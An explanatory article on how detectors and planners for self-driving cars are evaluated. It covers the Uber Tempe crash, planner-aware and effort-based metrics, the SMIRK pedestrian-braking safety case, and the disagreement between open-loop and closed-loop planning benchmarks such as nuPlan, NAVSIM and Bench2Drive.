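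Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians, and the detector's boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first pedestrian, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It never finds the fourth, which counts as 0. Average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of average precision over all object classes. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve and how closely a box must match the object.

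The 0.69 would be the same whether the fourth pedestrian was on a pavement 60 metres away or directly in front of the car.

Herzberg would have counted as detected under an accuracy score that ignored classes. A score for each class would have included errors, because Uber's system never labelled her a pedestrian, but they would have been a tiny part of the total. The driving dataset nuScenes, for example, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, labelled twice a second, so an event of 5.6 seconds would fill about 11 of its 40,000 labelled frames. Neither score would have measured the discarded positions or the braking delay, which both came after detection.

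The standard scores depend little on how far away the missed vehicles are. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) removed five vehicles from the correct detections in each nuScenes scene, sometimes near ones and sometimes distant ones. The dataset's official score, half of which is mAP, was roughly the same in both cases.

Standard scores also leave out the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Adding it helps, but *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it can be infinite in a critical situation. For example, a car five metres behind another at the same speed is not closing the gap, but it will probably crash if the leading car brakes hard. In Tempe, a time to collision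 based on the software's predictions would have shown no danger for about four seconds, because the paths it predicted for the pedestrian stayed outside the car's path.

### Scores that include the plan

Philion and colleagues proposed to measure a detector by how much its errors change what the car would do. They trained a planner on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. Given a map and the objects detected over the past two seconds, it outputs a probability for each position the car might occupy over roughly the next four seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, and compare the two outputs:

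PKL = Σ D( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

The sum runs over the future time steps, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the planner can only stop or continue, and it gives stopping a 90 percent chance when it receives the true objects but a 10 percent chance when it receives the detector's objects. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. The divergence is zero if the planner's two outputs are identical.

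PKL penalized missed vehicles more heavily when they were close or fast, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The researchers then chose 75 scenes in which PKL and the official nuScenes score differed on which set of errors was more dangerous, and asked online workers to judge. Of 730 responses, 79 percent matched PKL's ranking. Some workers' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task. Agreement with human intuition is also weaker evidence than a link to crashes.

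PKL would probably have missed what went wrong in Tempe. Its planner receives objects as boxes without classes, so the changes in Herzberg's classification would hardly have affected the score. The planner also receives the objects' past positions, which Uber's software discarded. A planner-aware score can expose a fault like Uber's only if it is computed with the prediction and planning software that the car uses.

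This makes it hard to compare detectors from different companies. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) ran two published planners on 1,440 recorded driving situations, using both the true objects and simulated detector output. In situations where the detector errors affected both planners, the planners' rankings of the situations had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.81. A ranking from one planner therefore applies only partly to another, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

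Other methods avoid a full planner and calculate the physical effort that an error demands. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the hardest braking it would require. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the closing speed, R is the distance and t is the delay before the brakes act, which they set at 0.3 seconds. They designed the score for missed objects, but the formula also shows what it costs to misjudge an object that the detector has found. With the speeds and distances from Tempe, and Herzberg as an obstacle in the lane, the car needed about 1.9 m/s² to stop short of her at first detection, which is moderate braking. At 2.5 seconds before impact it needed 4.7, still within Uber's limit of 7.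 At 1.2 seconds it needed 11, more than the roughly 9 m/s² that police found the car could manage on that road. Nearly all the harm came from the delay in working out where she was going, and mAP does not measure delay.

Kaul and colleagues score a false positive by multiplying the average unnecessary braking by its duration. In one nuScenes scene, a tracker followed a nonexistent object for 19 seconds, giving a speed loss of 26 km/h. Uber added its braking delay because of false alarms, so a developer who wants to remove such a delay safely needs to know how serious both kinds of error are. In Kaul and colleagues' tests, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for being critical. They recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to replace tests in which the car's actions change what happens next.

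Leaving objects out of such a score can hide dangerous errors. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) modifies average precision to count only unobstructed objects that matter to the plan. This removes many irrelevant errors, but it could also remove a child half hidden by a parked van. *EPSM* (2025) instead broadens the score to cover both object detection and lane detection, because a correctly detected car is still dangerous if the software puts it in the wrong lane.

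Even a score based on the car's decisions can be misleadingly high. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests a planner with hypothetical objects to find the regions where an object would make the car brake, so that the detector can examine those regions closely. On one dataset, agreement with the reference system was 97.5 percent, but the F1 score for braking episodes, which combines precision and recall, was only 47 percent. Most of the time, a car does not need to brake, so high overall agreement is easy to achieve.

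Even when a score reveals a dangerous decision, engineers still have to find the component responsible. *MoDitector* (2025), a simulation testing method, checks the planner's path against objects as the earlier components reported them. By that test, Uber's planner made no error 1.5 seconds before impact, because steering to the right of a stationary object is reasonable. The error was in the prediction that the pedestrian was stationary.

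### Errors that persist

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame gets another chance a fraction of a second later, so a small miss rate may seem harmless. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 1 percent of frames, and the car is in danger only if it misses the same person five times in a row. If each miss is independent, the probability for any given five frames is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in 10 billion.

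Now suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is persistently invisible to the model, perhaps because of an unusual posture or a coat that blends into the background. The detector misses this person in every frame. To keep the overall miss rate at 1 percent, it must miss everyone else in about 0.9 percent of frames. The probability of five misses in a row is then

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.009⁵ ≈ 10⁻³

This is 10 million times higher, although recall is 99 percent in both cases. The invisible pedestrians account for only a tenth of all missed frames but almost all of the danger. A faster camera would not help. If the car took ten frames in the same period, the calculation that assumes independent misses would give 10⁻²⁰, while the true figure would stay at about one in 1,000.

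The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, but real detectors do make persistent errors. Kaul and colleagues found a detector that missed a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. At ten labelled frames a second, that is around 160 misses in a row, which independent errors at a rate of 1 percent would practically never produce. The Uber system's error was also persistent, as it failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian for the full 5.6 seconds.

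Testers therefore need to count people as well as frames. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the invisible pedestrians, a test set needs about 3,000 different people, chosen to represent those the car will encounter. With only 500 people, the chance is 39 percent, even if the test set contains a million frames of them.

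## A pedestrian detector with a published safety case

Detection scores alone cannot show that a car is safe, so engineers combine them with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe is the first complete and open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. The system, SMIRK, brakes automatically for pedestrians, but only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They released the code, the test reports and 185 GB of image data, so outsiders can check the argument against the evidence.

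### An empty road in overhead sun

The developers deliberately chose an operational design domain with nearly ideal conditions:

- a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, with clear lane markings
- clear daytime weather, overhead sun and clean sensors
- a maximum speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h

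SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this falls below four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5s searches the camera image for a pedestrian. When it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and simple rules check that the object is physically plausible, for example that it is not in mid-air. If the object passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

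### From two hazards to numerical limits

The safety case begins with a single requirement that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a workshop, the project's partners identified two ways SMIRK could violate it. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which might be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It could also brake hard for something else, such as a traffic cone. This "ghost braking" can be fatal too, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

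The developers turned these hazards into two requirements on the pedestrian-recognition component, which consists of the detector and the checks on its output. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is below four seconds, and it must reject inputs that do not resemble its training data. They then set measurable limits. The results below come from the final test:

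| Requirement | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m: at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with more than one miss, within 80 m: at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process ten images a second. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and it took at most about 52 milliseconds to process an image.

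With the check switched on, the component had repeated misses in 2.3 percent of runs, which did not meet the written requirement of at most 1 percent. The developers counted this as a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3 percent.

The developers took the 93 percent figure from an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), the method they followed, and adapted other limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection. They did not calculate any of these limits from a tolerable number of deaths. They then confirmed that SMIRK could meet the limits, but this does not show that the limits are strict enough. For example, if every pedestrian appears in the same number of frames, a detector could miss one pedestrian in 100 in every frame they appear in and still meet the limit on repeated misses.

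### Eight people and five shapes

Developers of a learned component also have to specify its data. Borg and colleagues wrote requirements under four headings:

- Relevance: every image shows a road from the car's camera position.
- Completeness: the images cover all the domain's pedestrian types, distances from 10 to 100 metres, and partial views.
- Balance: the data represent both sexes and different ages fairly.
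- Accuracy: each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10 percent larger than necessary in any dimension.

All the images came from the simulator, whose catalogue had eight human figures. Each figure appears in 616 scenarios. In 560 of them it crosses the road, from either side, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56 it walks along the road. Another 100 scenarios contain spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids or cylinders, which represent everything that is not a pedestrian.

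The developers trained the detector on two men, one woman and the cylinder. They kept a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, the cube and the pyramid for the final test. Engineers who had not helped build the model ran this test, so it fairly measured whether the detector could recognise new figures.

However, the 208,884 test images contain only three different people, far too few to reveal a fault that affects one pedestrian in 1,000. The claim of completeness is also partly circular, because the developers decided which pedestrians belong in the domain by using the simulator's catalogue, in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men.

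### How the check for unfamiliar inputs rejected a road worker

The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, in SMIRK's case to 1,024 numbers, and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder learned from the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects an object if the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004. The developers chose this threshold so that the number of rejections roughly matched the number of unfamiliar objects in their validation data.

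At first they gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background masked the difference between a person and a cone, so they gave it only the part of the image inside the detected box. It still could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

The check worked well against ghost braking. It rejected every cube and pyramid in the final test and cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23. Without it, SMIRK would have exceeded its own limit on false positives. But the check also increased misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972.

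To see who was missed, the testers divided the data into slices, subsets that share a condition relevant to safety. These are the results over all distances:

| Slice | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Running | 56,846 | 716 | 1,882 |
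| Partly outside the camera's view | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover. The only man in the final test was the road worker, and he accounts for 92 percent of the misses the check added. He is a valid pedestrian in SMIRK's domain, but the autoencoder was trained on only three other adults. It measures how closely an object resembles them, which is a poor substitute for deciding whether the object is a person. Borg and colleagues discuss the errors on children and on people partly out of view, but not the road worker.

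All the added misses occurred within 50 metres. SMIRK keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so one bad frame can cancel braking for the rest of the encounter.

The check examines only objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, so it can cancel braking but cannot start it. With an attentive driver, it may be reasonable to accept more missed pedestrians in return for less ghost braking. A driverless car would have no driver to brake for the road worker, so it would have to slow down for an unfamiliar object instead of cancelling braking.

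### Testing the whole braking system

The developers also tested SMIRK as a whole. For pedestrians, they varied the starting side, distance, appearance, walking speed, crossing angle and car speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. They ran 25 of these, chosen by pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values at least once. Twenty-five scenarios can't include every pair, because six appearances and five angles alone make 30. No scenario has a child walking straight towards the car, for example.

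SMIRK braked as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds in all 25 tests with pedestrians, including four with the road worker. It avoided a collision in 23 of them. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit her at 16 metres per second, almost its original speed. SMIRK still passed this test, because the requirement was to start braking. It also passed all 13 tests with geometric shapes, and further tests in which the developers randomly changed the test parameters by up to 10 percent.

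### How AMLAS connects the evidence

A reader needs to know how all these results support the claim that the component is safe. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York developed, provides a process and a set of argument templates for this. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable requirements on the model.
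3. Data: they specify, collect and check separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: they train candidate models, test them internally and record why they chose one.
5. Verification: they test the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: they put the model into the system and test the two together.

Engineers repeat earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem. Each stage ends with an argument, drawn as a diagram that divides claims into narrower claims until each one is supported directly by evidence. The diagram also records context, such as the operational design domain, and assumptions used without proof.

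Here is SMIRK's argument about missed pedestrians, from the top claim to a test result:

1. The pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements within the stated domain. This assumes that the hazard workshop produced the right requirements.
2. The trained model meets those requirements. To support this, the developers translate them into requirements about missed pedestrians and ghost braking. A formal inspection by the project's partners is the evidence that the translation is valid.
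3. The component identifies pedestrians when the time to collision is below four seconds. This claim divides into performance (how often the component is right) and robustness (whether it stays right as posture, size and appearance vary).
4. The component meets each performance requirement, including the limit of 7 percent on pedestrians missed within 50 metres.
5. Testing shows that it meets this limit. The argument here depends on four supporting claims: testing is a suitable method, the testers were independent, the verification data are sufficient, and the test platform represents the one on which SMIRK will run.
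6. The evidence is 2,927 misses in 92,592 images, or 3.2 percent.

The calculation in step 6 is easy to check, while step 1 and the supporting claims in step 5 depend on judgement. If the verification data are not sufficient, the 3.2 percent is weak evidence about the domain, however carefully the engineers measured it. The assumption in step 1 matters even more for a real car. AMLAS covers only the learned component, and Hawkins and colleagues expect experts or regulators to set the acceptable level of risk before the process begins.

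### Most combinations of conditions have no data

Each of SMIRK's slices isolates one condition, but dangerous situations often combine several. Suppose a developer cares about ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether it is raining, whether the pedestrian is a child and whether a parked car hides part of the pedestrian's body. Those ten conditions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations.

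Now suppose that each condition holds for 10 percent of pedestrians, independently of the others, and that the test set contains 10,000 people. The expected number of people with a particular set of k conditions, and none of the others, is

10,000 × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ

| Conditions that hold | Combinations | Expected people in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,487 |
| 1 | 10 | 387 |
| 2 | 45 | 43 |
| 3 | 120 | 4.8 |
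| 4 or more | 848 | 0.5 or fewer |

To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate in a slice is below 7 percent, a tester needs 42 people in that slice, and the detector must detect all of them. This number comes from the same formula as the failure-free mileage. Only 56 of the 1,024 combinations would contain at least 42 people on average, and 848 would probably contain nobody. Collecting ten times as much data would help with combinations of three conditions but would still leave most of the table nearly empty.

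Finer categories make full coverage harder. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector for 43 kinds of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover everything, so they ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why these do not undermine the safety claim.

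### Choosing which images to examine

Engineers can also focus their limited testing on the slices that worry them most. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a protocol for this, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. A language model suggests risky conditions, and engineers review the list and turn each condition into a slice that software can identify. Each slice is weighted by how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard it makes detection, and how likely good average results are to make people overconfident. An image's score is the sum of its slices' weights, and engineers examine the highest-scoring images.

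Hüger tested the protocol on 1,000 images from real driving, of which only 200 could be examined. Pedestrians close to vehicles, who might be partly hidden, had the highest weight, at 0.23. Night had a weight of 0.19, small or distant pedestrians 0.15, and glare 0.11. The rate of "critical failure discovery" was 98.5 percent with the protocol and 34.0 percent with random selection.

This percentage is the share of the 200 selected images that belong to a risk slice and contain at least one missed pedestrian. The number of such images rose from 68 to 197. The percentage does not measure what share of all the detector's failures the protocol found, or how safe the detector is.

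Much of the increase follows from the definition. Only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any risk slice, so a random selection of 200 would contain about 73 of them. Even if the detector had failed on every one, random selection would have averaged only about 37 percent. It scored 34 percent, which suggests that the detector missed someone in roughly 93 percent of the images in risk slices. An engineer who ignored the weights and picked 200 of the 366 at random would probably have scored about 93 percent too. Failures were also easy to find, since the detector missed 95.5 percent of pedestrians in the random selection.

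The protocol cannot find conditions that are absent from the data, and it can miss rare ones. The 1,000 images included two at night and three with glare. The protocol selected both night images but none with glare, because small pedestrians had a higher weight and appeared in so many images. Software used a detector's output to identify the slices for small, crowded and partly hidden pedestrians, so those slices could not include an image in which the detector found nobody.

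RISC's reporting rule may be more useful than its selection method. It requires testers to publish their results and state which slices have too little data. For SMIRK, they would report that the 1,031 images of partly visible people show them at the edge of the camera's view, and that no image shows anyone behind a parked car.

### Objections to the safety case and the replies

SMIRK's evidence comes entirely from a simulator in which almost nothing varies unless the developers program it to. Apart from moving clouds, the background stays the same, so the data include very few of the objects that the detector might mistake for a person on a real road. All pedestrians have the same radar signal, and all the shapes share a simpler one. The developers had found in earlier work that similar tests in two simulators can give considerably different results. They think the requirements would carry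 over to a real car, but expect the work on data and deployment to change the most.

A safety case can also be persuasive without being sound. Developers write it to support a conclusion they want, and a reader who finds evidence under every claim may not check whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, either the 1 percent in SMIRK's requirement limiting repeated misses or the 3 percent in the results table must be wrong, yet the independent testers concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

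Borg and colleagues reply to such doubts by pointing out that their work is open to scrutiny. This is a good reply, since anyone can compare the two documents and find the mismatch, which would have been impossible if they had published only an accuracy score. But the reply is weaker for commercial systems. Even in this research project, the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

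Other advocates accept that the safety argument will be incomplete. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, then a safety expert at the car supplier Bosch, wrote that a perfect argument will never be possible at the design stage. He recommended monitoring the system in use to find weaknesses and wrong assumptions, and combining cameras with radar so that one can compensate for the other. Monitoring would probably reveal SMIRK's problem with road workers, but only after the system had been used near them.

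### What the car standards now require

Two international documents address much of this subject for cars. One of them, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that involve no fault and was published in full in 2022. Developers who follow it identify hazardous behaviour and the conditions that trigger it, and change the design where the risk is too high. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small, by criteria they must also define.

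ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach and the older rules for faults to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. It calls for safety requirements on the AI component, controls on its data, analysis of how it could fail, verification and validation, monitoring in operation, and an assurance argument that connects the evidence. Most of these steps are similar to those in AMLAS.

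Neither document sets a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector, so a company that follows both still has to explain why a rate such as SMIRK's 7 percent is low enough for its own car.

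## A planning benchmark whose two tests disagreed

Engineers can test a detector on recorded images because its output does not affect which image comes next. A planner's output moves the car, which changes what the sensors record afterwards.

An open-loop test ignores that effect. Researchers give the planner a recorded situation, compare its planned trajectory with the path the human driver took, and move on to the next recorded situation regardless of the plan. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, usually in a simulator, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up. The score depends on results such as collisions and progress along the route.

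Small errors can grow in a closed-loop test. Suppose a planner makes ten plans a second and each one adds a sideways error of 2 cm. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human's path before every plan, so it records 2 cm each time. In a closed-loop test, the car's distance from the path changes at each step according to

new offset = g × old offset + 2 cm

where g depends on how the planner responds to being off course. After 10 seconds, or 100 steps, the results are very different:

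- If g is 0.9, the planner corrects a tenth of its offset at each step, and the car stays within 20 cm of the path.
- If g is 1, the planner never corrects itself, and the car is 2 metres off.
- If g is 1.02, the planner gets slightly worse the further it strays, and the car is 6.2 metres off.

All three planners get the same open-loop score. The third case is a real danger for planners that learn by imitating people, because human drivers rarely stray far from their lane and so provide few examples of how to get back.

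The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives three more reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Open-loop scores often penalize a reasonable choice that differs from the human driver's, and they usually leave out the reactions of other road users. Closed-loop scores depend on details of the simulator and of the controller that turns plans into steering.

### The nuPlan result of 2023

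nuPlan was the first public benchmark to offer both tests on a large amount of real driving. It takes maps and traffic from 1,300 hours of recordings and turns them into 15-second scenarios. Planners receive the true positions of all objects, so the benchmark tests planning without any perception errors.

Its open-loop score measures how closely the planner predicts the human driver's position and heading over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score combines progress, comfort, speeding and time to collision, and is usually zero for a scenario in which the planner's car causes a crash. In one version of the closed-loop score, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in the second they react to the planner's car. All scores run from 0 to 100.

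Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared learned planners with hand-written rules on 1,118 scenarios. The simplest rules were the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old for following the vehicle ahead. It sets the car's acceleration to

a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s\* the desired gap, and a and δ are constants. On an empty road the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to half the desired size, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes at a rate of at least 3a.

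The researchers also built two planners. PDM-Closed uses the IDM to produce 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each for four seconds, assuming other road users keep a constant velocity, and picks the best. PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives only the centreline of the route and the car's recent motion.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
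|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Human's recorded path | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planner with the best open-loop score had no information about other vehicles, and it was the worst of the six at driving among recorded traffic. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is −0.89 between the open-loop and closed-loop scores with recorded traffic, and −0.77 with reacting traffic.

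In one scenario, the IDM took a different lane from the human driver but stayed safely on the road, so its open-loop score was low and its closed-loop score was high. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but once it was driving, its small errors accumulated and the car left the road.

Dauner and colleagues then found a way to raise the open-loop score without changing how the car drives. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so they kept that part of PDM-Closed's plan and used a neural network to adjust the rest to look more like a human's path. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, and the closed-loop scores stayed at 93 and 92. An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked 25 teams by the average of the three scores. Urban Driver averaged 75 and finished well above the IDM, which averaged 59 despite driving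 better in both closed-loop tests.

PDM-Closed had an advantage because it chooses between trajectories with a formula very similar to the benchmark's scoring formula, but this doesn't explain why the plain IDM also drove better than every learned planner. A more serious limitation is that the planners were given the true positions of objects, while a planner on a real road has to work from imperfect detections. Dauner and colleagues also tested only in one simulator, and their rule-based planners never change lanes.

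### Good scores without cameras

Open-loop planning results on the nuScenes dataset had a similar problem. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without camera or lidar input. It used only 21 numbers describing the car's recent motion and whether it should turn left, turn right or go straight. Its planned positions over three seconds were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 1.03 metres for UniAD, two leading planners that used cameras.

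VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14 percent against 0.19, but the difference was two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check was also unreliable because it divided the scene into squares half a metre wide, so coarse that it counted about 2 percent of the human drivers' own paths as collisions. The researchers called their network an "impractical toy" and offered it only as evidence against the benchmark.

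Part of its success came from information that a planner would not normally have. The turn instruction depended on where the human driver went in the next three seconds, and the past positions also came from human driving. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) removed the past positions and still got an average error of 0.35 metres. It also found that 73.9 percent of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where a planner can do well by continuing as before.

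They then replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones. Its perception failed completely, but its planning scores hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, it produced wildly impractical plans. VAD had evidently learned to rely on the car's speed and make little use of the cameras, which was enough to earn a top score on the benchmark.

Li and colleagues also counted how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road, which the usual scores did not measure. Paths from the network without cameras crossed it in 2.9 percent of cases and UniAD's paths in 1.6 percent, although UniAD's distance error was larger.

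### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Researchers responded to these results by changing both the scenes and the scores. *NAVSIM* (2024), by Dauner and a larger group, introduced a benchmark that uses real camera and lidar recordings. The planner makes one four-second plan, and a simple simulator moves the car along it while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

no collision × stays on road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

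Each term lies between 0 and 1, and a plan that hits another road user scores zero however comfortable it is. The formula doesn't compare the plan with the human's, so a reasonable plan loses no points for being different.

The group also removed easy scenes. Before this, a planner that only kept its speed and direction scored 79 percent, and the human drivers scored 91. On the remaining scenes, the planner scored 22 percent and the humans scored 95. Removing the easy scenes prevents the trick that worked on nuScenes, but the test is still open-loop, because the planner never has to deal with the results of its own plan.

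The second version of NAVSIM partly fixes that. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) reconstruct each scene in three dimensions from the recording. They then render camera images from positions the car never occupied, up to two metres to either side of the human's path and at various distances along it. The planner plans first from the real images and then from the rendered ones. Scores from the rendered images count more when the position is close to where the first plan would have taken the car. A planner that cannot recover from a small deviation therefore loses points, without the need for a full simulation.

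Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop. It uses CARLA, a simulator built with computer-game graphics, and has 220 short routes with 44 kinds of interaction, in traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A planner that completes a route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores 50, slightly more than the 49 for one that completes it and runs two red lights without hitting anyone. The share of routes completed without any infraction is easier to interpret.

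### Scores in 2026

Many recent planners are built on vision-language models, which learn from images and text before they are trained to drive. Some write out their reasoning before they plan. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) collects their published results, and the table gives a selection. The SparseDriveV2 score comes from *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), and the human score comes from *TerraTransfer++* (2026).

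| Planner | NAVSIM, first version | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive routes without infractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 65.0 | 40% |
| Human driver | 94.8 | – | – |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |
| Reasoning-VLA | 91.7 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.8 | 58% |
| TakeVLA | – | 89.7 | 74% |

Unlike Reasoning-VLA, AutoVLA and TakeVLA, EvaDrive is not built on a large pretrained model. It matches the human drivers on NAVSIM, but on 60 percent of Bench2Drive's routes it commits an infraction or fails to finish.

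A planner can match the human score on NAVSIM without driving as safely as the humans did, because it can make up for collisions by driving further in the four seconds. The human drivers got full marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and lost points almost entirely on progress, where they scored 87.5. DriveSuprim, another planner in Wang and colleagues' comparison, has a total of 93.5, with 91.3 for progress and 98.6 for avoiding collisions. That last score means it caused a collision in at least 1.4 percent of scenes, or about once in every five minutes of simulated driving. This isn't a real-world crash rate, because the scenes are deliberately difficult and the other vehicles can't react, but no human driver in the recordings hit anything.

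Scores on NAVSIM are now so close that real improvement is hard to tell from chance. Many developers also train planners with the benchmark's scoring formula as the reward, so a high score partly reflects that the planner has learned the formula.

Planners have more room to improve on the harder scenes of NAVSIM's second version. In March 2026, PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that uses the true positions of all objects, led the leaderboard with 56.6. The best learned planner, DrivoR, scored 54.5. Learned planners have therefore nearly caught up with the rules that beat them in 2023, although both lose almost half the available points. A network that uses only the car's past motion scored 14.1.

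Some papers report much higher scores for the second version, up to 89.9 in the post-training survey, compared with 90.3 for human drivers in *SimWAM* (2026). They get these scores by applying the new formula to the old scenes. Cao and colleagues discourage this because it leaves out the rendered images that test whether a planner can recover.

Waymo's open dataset for this kind of planner also uses an open-loop test, but it accounts for reasonable alternatives differently, by comparing each plan with three trajectories that people have rated from 0 to 10. The best score in the post-training survey is 7.99, for a planner called Poutine.

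### Whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop ones

Wang and colleagues looked for planners with published results on both kinds of benchmark. For seven planners, the rank correlation between distance from the human's path and the Bench2Drive driving score was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance should go with better driving, but one this weak could easily arise by chance. For eight planners with NAVSIM scores, the correlation was 0.90.

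The correlation of 0.90 comes from only eight planners, and a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.98. The post-training survey also lists both scores for three other planners, EvaDrive, AutoVLA and DriveDPO. Adding them lowers the correlation to 0.63, mostly because of EvaDrive. That figure may be too low, because Wang and colleagues included only planners whose configuration they considered consistent across the two benchmarks, and the three additions have not had that check. Still, a developer choosing between two good planners shouldn't rely on the correlation being as high as 0.90.

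Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress correlated most strongly with closed-loop driving (0.83) and avoiding collisions least (0.45). The eight planners' collision scores lay between 97.8 and 99.5, too close together to rank the planners reliably, so the low correlation doesn't show that collisions are unimportant.

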